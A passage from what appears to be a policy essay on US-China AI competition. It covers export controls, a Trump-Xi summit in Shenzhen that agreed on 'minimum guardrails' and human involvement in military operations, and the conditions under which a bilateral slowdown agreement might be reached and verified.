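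But competing is different from running a crash programme. Whatever the United States does, Chinese labs would almost certainly keep following the frontier, and Beijing would keep paying for chips. American policy is more likely to influence whether Beijing pools those chips, hides the work and cuts corners on safety. Stalin, for comparison, had only a small atomic bomb programme during the war and made it an emergency after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but American success made the effort more urgent.

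Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the United States still has something to lose by starting a state race. But avoiding a Manhattan Project might not reassure Beijing. American companies are already spending far more than the original project cost, and Chinese leaders may not care much whether a company or the Army reaches superintelligence first.

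Export controls add to the problem. Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while Washington restricts China's access to chips. A Chinese official could easily see this as an attempt to secure American dominance, with safety as the excuse. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Supporters of controls can answer that a weaker China would have more reason to negotiate, but it might also have more reason to attempt sabotage.

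### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and China had made some progress before their leaders met in Shenzhen. After Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They would also start regular talks, with a meeting due by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress had urged them to discuss slowing AI development.

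Trump soon played down the idea of working with China on AI. On 26 September he said he would rather not "integrate" because the United States was far ahead. Three days later he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

At their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders went a little further. Trump told NBC that both thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed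 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work.

The Chinese accounts are more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that Trump suggested closer cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. Neither report mentions minimum guardrails or a promise about military operations.

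The leaders announced nothing about how quickly labs may automate their research, how much compute labs may use or how either country could check on the other. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they also left the dispute over chips open. Washington had tightened its rules on advanced chips three days before the meeting. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", so it does little to limit the race. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

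### Which accounts make agreement easier

An agreement to slow down automated AI research would be easiest to reach if Beijing mainly wants to put AI to use. China could keep putting existing models into factories and hospitals, and would give up little that its leaders care about. But a follower also benefits when the leader slows down, so Washington might suspect Beijing of using a safety agreement to catch up.

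If Beijing has made AGI a goal, it would be harder to persuade to slow down. But a national project under one command would make it easier for Beijing to carry out an agreement, because one office could order a slowdown.

A crash programme in chips complicates any agreement to limit AI, because Beijing might accept limits on models but not on its chip factories, which it needs for phones and weapons as well as AI. It would probably ask Washington to relax export controls in return. People who see those controls as the source of America's safety margin would consider that too large a concession.

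If rival firms and provinces set the pace, Beijing might sign an agreement and then struggle to enforce it. But only a few Chinese labs can train a model near the frontier, and all of them need chips and official approval, which would make enforcement easier. Published weights would be harder to control, because Beijing can't recall them.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. By then Beijing would have little left to bargain with, and in the months before, it would have its strongest reason to gamble on sabotage or a crash programme. An earlier deal would avoid that danger, but each side would need to believe that the other was keeping its promises. Amodei's outside evaluators could check this at an American lab, but it is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington letting the other's evaluators into labs such as DeepSeek and OpenAI.
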